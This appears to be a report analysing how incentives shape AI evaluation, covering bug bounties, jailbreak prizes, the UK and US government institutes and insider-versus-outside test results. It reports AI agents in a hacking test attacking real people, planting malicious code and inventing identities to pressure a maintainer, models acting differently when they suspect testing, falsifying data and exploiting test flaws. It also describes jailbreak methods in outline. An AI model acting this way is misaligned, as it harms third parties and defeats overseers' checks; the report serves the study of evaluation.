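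The result applies more directly to the peer review of red-team papers, because reviewers may be working on similar attacks. They could delay or block a real finding by calling it unoriginal or unimportant. Researchers can avoid this by posting their papers online before review, as Carlini did, but then readers have to judge the findings without a reviewer's help.

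## Bug bounty programs

A bug bounty is a company's standing offer to pay outsiders for flaws they find in its products. The browser maker Netscape pioneered the idea in 1995, and many large technology companies now run them. Bounty hunters usually earn money only if they find a flaw, whereas academics who find nothing wrong with a model may lose a publication.

Developers pay both contractors and bug bounty hunters, but hunters earn money only for adverse findings, while a contractor on a flat fee earns the same for a clean report. Hunters therefore have no financial reason to go easy on the developer and, if anything, are tempted to report too much. The developer's interests can still bias the findings, because the company writes the rules, judges the reports and often controls what the public hears.

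### From scope to disclosure

A company first publishes a scope, which lists the products and kinds of flaw it will pay for. A hunter who finds a flaw reports it in enough detail for someone else to reproduce it. The company's staff then triage the report, checking whether the flaw is real, new and within scope. They rate its severity, decide the payment and pass the flaw to engineers. Platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which connect companies with hunters, emerged partly because programs were wasting effort on invalid and duplicate reports, according to *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (2023).

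A bug bounty's scope can exclude a failure before anyone looks for it. In March 2026, OpenAI opened a public bounty for safety problems, such as attacks in which an outsider's text takes control of a user's AI agent (OpenAI, 2026). Such an attack qualifies only if it works at least half the time. This rule saves staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes an attack that would harm one in five of the users it targets. The program also excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI covers through private campaigns on subjects such as biological weapons.

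The company also decides how serious a flaw is. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025), a study of Google's program by the company's researchers, describes how Google posts a table of maximum rewards but has its reviewers set the final sum. A company can save money and avoid embarrassment by calling a serious flaw minor, but it can't do this too often because good hunters can work elsewhere.

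Loyalty bonuses could make bug hunters less willing to leave a company's program after a dispute. OpenAI introduced a five-tier loyalty scheme in November 2026, with larger bonuses at higher tiers (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A hunter in the top tier gives up more by moving to another company's program.

Researchers may also have to wait for a fix before they are paid. According to Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*, Google's Chrome team considers a valid report for a reward once the flaw has been fixed. That rule would work poorly for AI models because some of their failures may have no complete fix.

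Companies typically don't pay for duplicates, which are reports of a flaw someone else has already reported. In *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023) studied more than 31,000 valid reports about Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Duplicates made up 15% of the reports for Chromium and 21% for Firefox. Not paying for them is reasonable, since a second report usually tells the company little. But when the first report is confidential, the hunter has to take the company's word that it exists.

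Disclosure terms vary even within one company. OpenAI publicly lists confirmed security flaws and credits the people who reported them if they ask, but participants in its bounty program for biological weapons risks sign a non-disclosure agreement. A safe harbor may protect them from a lawsuit, but it doesn't give them a right to publish, and they have no equivalent of Project Zero's 90-day disclosure deadline to pressure the company.

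### The flaws that don't pay

Bounties can steer hunters away from the worst flaws. Suppose a hunter can look for either a minor or a serious flaw in the same AI agent. The expected pay per hour for each search is the chance of finding the flaw, times the chance of being the first to report it, times the reward, divided by the hours spent.

| | Minor flaw | Serious flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of searching | 10 | 100 |
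| Chance of finding it | 40% | 10% |
| Chance of being first | 75% | 95% |
| Reward | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected pay per hour | $30 | $19 |
| Harm prevented by a first report | $5,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected harm prevented per hour | $150 | $950 |

The hunter looks for the minor flaw, although an hour spent looking for the serious one would prevent about six times as much harm. The company would have to offer more than about $31,600 for the serious flaw to change the hunter's mind. A hunter who lives on bounties would probably need a larger offer, because the search for the serious flaw takes longer and ends without pay nine times in ten.

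Bug hunters seem to respond to differences in rewards. In July 2024 Google raised the maximum reward for flaws in its most important systems from $31,337 to $101,010 and left the lowest tier unchanged. Wang and colleagues examined 957 flaws that outsiders reported between January 2023 and December 2024. After the increase, Google received reports of three more top-tier flaws a month on average, and reports of exceptional quality rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month. Two Google programs that kept their old rewards saw no significant change.

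Veterans found many of the extra high-value flaws. They may have been able to find them all along but hadn't thought it worth their time. Google attracted no more newcomers than before, but a few of them were unusually productive.

The effect was weaker by another measure. The number of flaws that Google's own reviewers rated high or critical in severity rose by 55%, although the average payment for them more than tripled. Wang and colleagues caution that something other than the payments may have changed at the same time.

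At OpenAI, bug hunters who can look for either conventional security flaws or safety flaws have a financial reason to choose security. The safety program launched with payments of up to $7,500, according to the technology reporter Tom Quinn, when the maximum for a security flaw was $100,000. OpenAI has since raised its security rewards again, and Pogorelec puts the new maximum at $172,000 with bonuses. Maximum rewards are a poor guide to typical pay, but safety flaws would have to be much easier to find to make up for a gap that large.

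Hunters who expect rewards to rise may also wait for the increase before reporting a flaw. OpenAI reduced that temptation in November by applying the new rates to reports it hadn't yet paid for. It also topped up bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days.

### What software bounties find

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) is the classic study of browser bounties. Over three years, Chrome's program paid about $580,000 in 501 bounties, or roughly $1,160 each, and Firefox's paid about $570,000 in 190 bounties, or roughly $3,000 each. Bounty hunters reported 28% of the patched flaws in Chrome's security advisories and 24% of those in Firefox's. Both programs were cost-effective compared with hiring full-time researchers.

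Chrome's bug bounty program offered a small chance of a large payment, while Firefox's paid a fixed amount. Chrome's program found far more flaws per dollar, but the comparison can't show which scheme motivates bug hunters better, because the browsers also differed. Most people rewarded by either program received only one reward, and few could have made a living from bounties.

Returns also fall as a hunter keeps working on the same product. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart et al., 2017) studied 35 public programs on HackerOne and found that the chance of finding another flaw in a program fell so quickly that companies could hardly raise rewards enough to compensate. Hunters therefore had a strong incentive to move to newly launched programs, where easy flaws remained. A bounty program may stop receiving reports because hunters have left, even if many flaws remain.

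Testers who have spent months on a product have already found most of what their own methods can reveal. Newcomers with different tools and habits can still find flaws that those methods would miss. Companies therefore want many hunters, but having more of them gives each one a smaller chance of finding a flaw first, and so less reason to start a long search.

Atefi and colleagues found that outside hunters and internal teams reported different kinds of flaw. In Chromium, internal reports most often concerned code that read or wrote beyond the memory set aside for it, while outsiders most often reported code that used memory it had already released. When two people found the same flaw, they often found it within days of each other, which suggests that a limited number of flaws are easy to find, though others may stay hidden for a long time.

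Bug bounty hunters didn't always concentrate on the flaws that attackers used. About 63% of the exploited Firefox flaws were critical, compared with 26% of those that outsiders reported. Atefi and colleagues could identify only 18 exploited flaws in Firefox and 37 in Chromium, so these differences are tentative.

The temptation to report too much has become a bigger problem since AI tools made reports easy to write. By 2025, worthless AI-generated reports were overloading some programs' reviewers. GitHub split its bounty into public and private schemes in July 2026 after a flood of such reports, according to *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026).

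Invitation-only programs save reviewers' time but can shut out the newcomers who make a bounty useful. In *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019), Trail of Bits asks how hunters can get an invitation if they have had no chance to establish a reputation. It also discusses a proposal to give talented hunters grants even if they find nothing, which it says differs little from hiring a consulting firm to audit the code. Trail of Bits is itself a security consultancy, but the comparison is fair, because a grant pays for a search whatever the result and so removes the reward for finding something.

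### AI companies' bounties

Several AI bounties offer their largest prizes for a universal jailbreak, a single prompting strategy that gets a model to answer a whole set of forbidden questions.

| Program | Task | Top prize | Who could enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, announced 2024 | Ten questions about weapons of mass destruction | $15,000 | Invited applicants |
| Anthropic, February 2025 | Eight questions about chemical weapons | $20,000 | The public |
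| Anthropic, May 2025 | Universal jailbreak of unreleased safeguards | $25,000 | Invited applicants |
| OpenAI, GPT-5, 2025 | Ten biological and chemical questions | $25,000 | Accepted applicants |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5, 2026 | Five biological questions | $25,000, later $50,000 | Accepted or invited testers |

These definitions are strict enough that a hunter who gets detailed answers to nine questions out of ten has found a serious failure but may receive only a discretionary award. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered a separate $10,000 prize for getting all ten questions answered with several different prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) left awards for partial success entirely to the company's discretion, and covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool.

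The developer also decides how detailed an answer must be to count as a success. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes tests of a later version of Anthropic's safeguards in which an AI grader scored each answer. An answer succeeded if it scored at least half as high as one from a model without safeguards. A higher threshold would make the same safeguards look stronger.

An outside organizer can make some of these decisions instead of the developer. Gray Swan, an AI security company, relaunched a contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from several leading developers (Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). But a security company may itself benefit from alarming results.

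### When nobody claims the prize

Anthropic's first bounty in the table tested a prototype of its classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs. The paper *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 800 people applied, Anthropic invited 405, and about 183 actively participated. Nobody found a universal jailbreak in two months. In its summary, Anthropic estimates that the effort took more than 3,000 hours. The paper's central estimate is 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), based on fewer than 60 survey responses.

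A result like this is good evidence against a flaw only if the flaw would be easy to find. Suppose a reader starts with a 30% estimate that a universal jailbreak exists, and that each of the 183 participants would independently have a 1% chance of finding it. If it exists, the chance that they all miss it is 16%, so the reader should lower the estimate to about 6%. If each participant had a 0.1% chance, the chance that they all miss it would be 83%, and the estimate should fall only to about 26%. The evidence is weaker if many participants tried the same familiar methods.

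The $15,000 prize may not have given participants much reason to persist, since it comes to $5 an hour when spread over 3,000 hours. Many were probably working for interest or reputation, and some may have stopped once the obvious approaches failed. A participant could also find a jailbreak and not report it.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the company's next test, a week in February 2025 when anyone could attack an updated version of the system. Anthropic counted 339 participants and about 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. A five-day test would have given Anthropic a second clean result to report.

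The two tests aren't directly comparable. The prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, and the updated version was less restrictive, which may have made it easier to beat. Participants in the second test could also use an automated grader to check quickly whether an answer was good enough, while a real attacker would have to try following the instructions to find out.

Anthropic judged that one of the four successful participants had found a universal jailbreak, that another was a borderline case, and that the other two hadn't met the definition. A less candid company could have announced only one success. Anthropic reported all four and paid the participants $55,000 in total, although it had promised only $30,000.

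Anthropic disclosed less about its next program. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced an invitation-only test of unreleased safeguards on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a May 22 update, Anthropic said the test was over and participants would move on to Claude Opus 4, but it gave no results.

OpenAI's terms for GPT-5.5 are more restrictive, because the non-disclosure agreement covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Keeping the prompts secret is sensible, but the agreement appears to stop a winner from even revealing that the safeguards failed.

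In July 2026, OpenAI turned the bounty into a continuing private program and doubled the prize, but didn't say whether anyone had won the original one (OpenAI, 2026). The company may have wanted more effort because nobody had succeeded, or it may have wanted more testing after someone did. Outsiders can't tell whether anyone won unless OpenAI publishes the number of participants, the hours they spent and the number of successes.

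## Government institutes

A government institute can criticize a developer without losing a fee, but ministers set its budget and mandate, and they may want their country's AI industry to grow. It could also lose access to unreleased models, which companies usually provide under voluntary agreements. Institutes also recruit from the industry. Early leaders of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) included Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI.

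Depending on companies can bias an institute differently from depending on national policy. An institute that needs companies' permission has a reason to go easy on whichever companies grant it, wherever they are based. An institute that needs its ministers' approval has a reason to reach conclusions that suit them, which could mean playing down a local company's flaws or playing up a foreign one's. Ministers who want a new safety law might welcome alarming results about companies at home.

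The effects of the two kinds of dependence are hard to tell apart in the United States because both would make the American institute more lenient with American companies than with Chinese ones. American companies control the unreleased models that the institute wants to test, while DeepSeek and several other Chinese developers publish models that anyone can download.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

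The British government set up the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It announced the new name on the same day as an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, as Dunton (2026) notes in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The department is also responsible for helping technology businesses grow.

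AISI began without legal power to demand a model from anyone. It calls itself a "trusted testing partner" of the developers, a status that lets it switch off some of the filters ordinary users face. A company that ended this arrangement would attract bad publicity, so AISI probably has more leverage than a small nonprofit. But a company could stay in the arrangement and give AISI less time to test.

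AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) says that outside evaluators often have legitimacy because they are independent and free of conflicts of interest. It also says they should be a "constructive partner" to developers. An evaluator can usually be both independent and constructive, but the two aims conflict when a developer objects to a finding.

According to the same document, AISI began with automated tests that took a few days, then followed up worrying or surprising results with more intensive work, up to several weeks of expert red teaming. This is a sensible way to ration experts' time, but red teamers may never examine a failure that the automated tests miss. AISI acknowledged that it didn't know how often this would happen, and said that the science was too immature for anyone to certify a system as safe.

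AISI has published both anonymous and named results. Its first results, in May 2024, didn't name the models. That November, AISI and its American counterpart published a joint test of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The American institute found that publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's safeguards in most cases. Anonymous results help an institute keep its access, and they can still show how the industry is doing. But they put little pressure on any one company, and outsiders can't check them.

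### The July 2026 incident

On July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving its research systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute had been testing seven models on a hacking challenge. In ten of the 122 runs, AI agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several identities to pressure its maintainer into accepting the code, but the maintainer refused.

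AISI was the first to disclose the incident, on August 4. Anthropic responded that it looked forward to learning more from AISI while it carried out its own investigation, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI named the models responsible, attributing 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It counted misbehavior in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. These rates allow only a rough comparison, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

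Anthropic and OpenAI are two of the companies whose cooperation AISI needs most, so naming them went against its interest in access. AISI also made its account more credible by admitting its own mistakes. It had left internet access open without monitoring the agents as they worked, and had misconfigured some tasks so that they seemed impossible to solve by the intended route.

However, AISI could hardly have kept the incident quiet, because the agents had left traces on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, and AISI had to contact the people affected. The disclosure is therefore weak evidence of what AISI would do with a failure that only it and the developer knew about. The disclosure also helped AISI make the case for its work, as it called this "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover".

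AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident independently. METR doesn't depend on AISI's budget, but it needs access from Anthropic and OpenAI, so it may find it easier to criticize AISI than to criticize the developers.

### America's CAISI

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It was the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. The administration also told CAISI to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology, so the same office that looks for flaws in American models has to defend American companies' interests abroad.

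CAISI tests unreleased models under agreements with their developers. It first signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 and has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. In May 2026 it also signed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as NIST reported in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

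The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but had not released it a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked whether it would stop companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it did, AISI could lose access to American models even if it had good relations with the companies.

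By November CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, in line with an executive order on "Super Intelligence" terminology described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. The administration had fired one director within days of hiring him in April, and his replacement had resigned after a few months. The center's budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

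Two former officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this could lead to findings being altered or muted to please the technology industry. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Nobody has shown that the White House changed a finding, but the center has good reason to avoid displeasing the White House because the center's director can be fired within days.

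OpenAI had urged policymakers to give the center more money and support. This lobbying makes the center partly dependent on a developer it tests, even if the company sincerely wants a competent government tester.

### DeepSeek and the choice of comparison

CAISI's best-known work concerns Chinese models. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed it to publish evaluations of them and to look for "malign foreign influence". NIST announced the first evaluation on September 30, 2025, in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks.

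The largest differences were in security. With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

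The announcement was openly political. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called the work an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Eric Hartford, who develops open models, argued that the evaluation was a political attack presented as science.

Some of the choices support that criticism. NIST's summary says that DeepSeek's models cost more than "comparable U.S. models", but it cites only one, which cost 35% less on average. It also reports how often models repeated the Chinese government's narratives but mentions no similar test for narratives from any other government.

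The jailbreaking result is harder to dismiss. In January 2025, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania used an automated jailbreaking method on DeepSeek's R1 with 50 harmful prompts, and all 50 worked. Cisco sells AI security products, so it had a reason to publicize weak safeguards, but it had no obvious reason to share CAISI's bias. However, the same method worked 96% of the time on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 26% of the time on OpenAI's o1-preview, both American models. DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but the size of the gap between Chinese and American models depended heavily on which American models the tester picked.

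CAISI can also argue that outside tests of Chinese models fill a need. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of the 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Only nine models had published results by launch. The companies may have tested more models privately, and the count doesn't show how American developers compare.

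### Eight months behind, or two

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) puts this later model about eight months behind the best American ones, while DeepSeek's own figures implied a gap of about two months. The difference shows how much the choice of tests can matter. The table compares V4 Pro with two American models on the nine benchmarks that CAISI used.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
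|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Average of the other six, in coding, science and mathematics | 88% | 87% | 92% |

On the last six tests, DeepSeek's model was level with Opus 4.6. It fell behind on the first three, none of which DeepSeek had included in its own report. PortBench and the puzzle set aren't public, so developers can't easily train a model on the answers. DeepSeek's high scores elsewhere may therefore partly reflect training on public tests. The first three tests may also happen to suit American models.

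To guard against bias, CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance, used the settings DeepSeek recommended, and reproduced one of the scores DeepSeek had reported. Committing in advance stops an evaluator from dropping tests after seeing the results, but the evaluator can still choose tests it expects a rival to fail.

CAISI also gave each of five subjects equal weight, so the puzzle test counted as much as three mathematics tests together. By simple averages, this widens the gap between Opus 4.6 and V4 Pro from 4.8 percentage points to 7.7. CAISI used a more complex statistical model, but still had to choose how to weight the tests. Outsiders can download V4 Pro and rerun the public tests, but they can't repeat the full comparison while PortBench remains private. Publishing PortBench would let developers train on it.

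CAISI also reported results that went against the American government's interests, and those deserve extra weight for that reason. It called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had tested, and found it cheaper to run than the closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state newspaper China Daily, reported that the performance gap had shrunk to about 3%, the smallest on record. That could be consistent with CAISI's eight-month gap, because when the leading models all score above 90% on a test, even a large difference in ability may add only a few points. Each government's version uses the unit that makes its own side look better.

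### What CAISI publishes about American models

CAISI has reported flaws in American products too. In September 2025, the same month as the DeepSeek evaluation, it disclosed two security vulnerabilities it had found in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI had already fixed them, and CAISI presented the work as a collaboration with American companies to promote secure innovation.

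OpenAI got a private warning, time for repairs and a friendly headline, while DeepSeek got a headline about "shortcomings and risks". Security practice explains some of the difference. Testers usually report a flaw privately if the company can repair it, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. But the two announcements would still leave a casual reader with very different impressions of which company had a security problem.

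NIST also combined the American models into one figure when it summarized the jailbreaking results. This made the contrast with DeepSeek easy to see and left out a comparison that would have made the weakest American model look bad.

Since the center stopped publishing, readers often can't tell which models it has tested, though they know it has agreements with five American developers. The lack of a published result is therefore only weak evidence of a bad one, as in Golding's model of sellers whose tests may be inconclusive.

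### Who runs the tests in a joint exercise

Several governments could test a model together, so that no single country's interests decide the result. An international network of government institutes published reports on three such exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* uses these reports to work out what each of the network's ten members did.

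| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Led all or part | Ran models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In every exercise, the institutes that led the work also ran the models and built the tools for analyzing the results. In February 2025, Singapore tested two models in ten languages on its own platform, wrote the guide for judging answers, and led the analysis. The members discussed which categories of harm to cover, but Singapore turned those categories into tests. Kenya judged and analyzed the answers in Kiswahili.

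Kenya had a larger part in the July exercise, which tested AI agents. It wrote ten new tasks that reflected local concerns about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran those tasks and supplied the scoring rules. If Kenya had suspected that a different prompt would expose a worse failure, it would apparently have had to ask Singapore to try it.

An institute that controls scoring could considerably change a model's apparent failure rate by choosing a different grader. In the July exercise, AI graders disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of judgments, depending on which model did the grading. On the same answers, the graders at the two ends of that range would disagree with each other at least 26% of the time. The graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenyan staff were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili but had little control over the grading.

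None of this shows that Singapore or Britain favored anyone. The reports may leave out some of the smaller participants' work, and an institute may have preferred a limited role. Canada, a rich country, has no record of running models either, so money alone doesn't explain who was in charge. By October 2026 the network had published no joint exercise after the third, in which the United States did not take part.

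## Whether different evaluators find different failures

Evaluators with different stakes often report different failures in the same system, as we would expect if incentives shape findings. But they usually also differ in access, time, skill and assigned scope, any of which could have the same effect. The ICML mapping of 519 evaluations can't settle the question because it records who was behind each test rather than what they found.

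The largest comparison of findings concerns AI's effects on society rather than red teaming. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, 211 of them entirely by outsiders. It scored how well they covered seven subjects, from zero for no evaluation to three for one described in enough detail to interpret properly. The subjects were bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups of people, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content.

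Developers' reports averaged 0.77 for detail and outside papers averaged 2.64. These scores don't measure whether the tests were sound, and how the researchers chose sources probably widens the gap. They searched for outside papers by subject, so a paper on bias was included because it evaluated bias. They selected developers' reports by model release instead, and a report scored zero on any subject it left out.

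Changes over time are better evidence about incentives. Developers' reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Meta published detailed bias evaluations for its early Llama models but only vague mentions for its latest release. The developers presumably still had the data and skill to report more. Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people who worked for developers. One called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad. Another said companies often run only evaluations that help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. That would reduce what they find as well as what they report.

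Commercial motives can't explain everything, because nonprofit developers' release reports averaged 0.56, the same as companies'. One interviewee suggested that nonprofits evaluate less because they have less money.

### Insiders and outsiders on the same model

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) allows a closer comparison, because OpenAI's staff and several outside teams examined the same model for similar risks.

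| Question | OpenAI's own result | Outside result |
|---|---|---|
| Can it troubleshoot virology experiments? | 55.8% of questions right | SecureBio: 57.8% |
| Will it attack computers outside its task? | No attacks on two planted targets | AISI: attacks in 60 of 499 simulated runs |
| Can testers jailbreak its safeguards? | Yes, in automated searches | Four firms: nothing that met OpenAI's criteria |
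| Can it break into well-protected software? | Yes, a browser and an operating system | Irregular: no success on fully hardened targets |

The virology results agree closely, as expected from a fixed test. OpenAI counted refusals as wrong answers, while SecureBio excluded them. If OpenAI had excluded them too, its score would have been about 60%, slightly above SecureBio's instead of slightly below. With 322 questions, chance could explain either gap.

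The results on attacks outside the task look more suspicious. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July, so the company had a strong interest in showing that its new model would respect limits. It gave the model very hard hacking problems and planted a shortcut in nearby systems, but the model never attacked those systems. AISI instead simulated a hacking test in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, the model wrote malicious code for a public software project or invented identities to deceive the project's maintainers.

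The design of the tests could explain the whole difference. When AISI told the model more explicitly that the internet was off limits, attacks fell from 60 in 499 runs to 2 in 500, even though the evaluator and its incentives stayed the same. The model also often suspected that AISI's environment was simulated, so it might behave better in a real one. OpenAI published AISI's result beside its own, and later added a warning that its own clean result didn't prove the model would respect every limit.

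On the last two questions, the insiders had the more alarming results, contrary to what self-interest alone would predict. OpenAI's red-teaming systems had access to the model's private reasoning and the rules its safeguards followed. One part of the search used an estimated 200,000 hours of computing on an A100-class chip. The four outside firms could see which safeguard had blocked an attack, but apparently not the model's reasoning. OpenAI may also have fixed the failures it found before the firms began testing, and it is unclear whether those failures would have met the criteria it applied to the firms' findings.

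In the tests on well-protected software, OpenAI's staff let the model use the web and up to 64 helper agents. After 29 hours, the model broke into a version of a browser that lacked some of the usual protections, and it broke into the official release after another 12 hours. Irregular, a security company, tested the model without public internet access. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* and OpenAI's system card both give an overall score of 86 of 226 challenges, so OpenAI didn't alter that number.

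Insiders don't always have a reason to hide such results. A jailbreak found before release can be fixed, and hacking skill can help sell a model to security companies. But OpenAI classified the model's hacking ability as "Critical", which obliged it to add costly safeguards, so the finding wasn't purely promotional.

A later outside test also found strong hacking abilities. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a simulated company network that had passed a security review and had no planted way in. With safeguards off, both models broke into it. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the newer model succeeded in all 12 runs.

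SecureBio, an outside evaluator, found a problem in that newer model's safeguards before its release. *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of whether the model would help someone evade biological screening. An early version with its outer filters switched off rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. Versions with the full safeguards had refused throughout. The report doesn't show whether OpenAI's staff had missed the problem, already knew about it, or had sent the wrong version.

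AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, OpenAI said it had addressed the problem and that its own outside red-teaming campaigns had confirmed the fix. AISI couldn't properly test the final version, so the only confirmation came from testing that OpenAI had arranged, and no independent evaluator could check it.

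Evaluators can also agree, as when Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 rated the risk from automated AI research as low and reported that METR's testing was consistent with that rating. But agreement is weak evidence against bias when both evaluators may have avoided the same questions. Some results can't be compared across evaluators. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results for those models, partly because the results depended on Anthropic's internal testing tools.

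### How much access and time vary

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into what evaluators can do with the model, what they know about it, and how long they have. It proposes three levels of access.

| Level | Use of the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send prompts and read answers and reasoning, with filters on or off | Outline of the training data; details of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
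| 2 | Also retrain it on chosen examples and see how likely it was to pick each word | Also how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days |
| 3 | Also inspect and change its internal workings | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 business days |

The 20-day figure comes from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Actual tests are often much shorter. Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra 14 weekdays after getting access.

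If an evaluator has a 3% chance of finding a particular failure on each day of testing, its chance of finding it is about 9% in three days and 46% in 20. One evaluator could therefore be five times as likely to find the failure as another with the same incentives and skill, just because it had more time. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, but said that low rates of misbehavior weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment, because Apollo had too little time and the model often showed awareness of being tested.

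More time doesn't fully make up for shallow access to a model. Charnock and colleagues note that a hidden trigger planted in a model may be very hard to find from its answers, even for an evaluator who has seen all the training data. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried the deepest level of access on any leading developer's closed model.

An evaluator's skill and effort also affect what it finds. AISI's experts beat GPT-5.5's safeguards by building a tool that repeated a successful trick throughout a conversation, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). In another AISI test, letting models process ten times as much text improved their performance by up to 59%. Scoring decisions can matter just as much. METR estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, but the estimate was only six hours when METR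 excluded successes the model achieved by exploiting flaws in the test.

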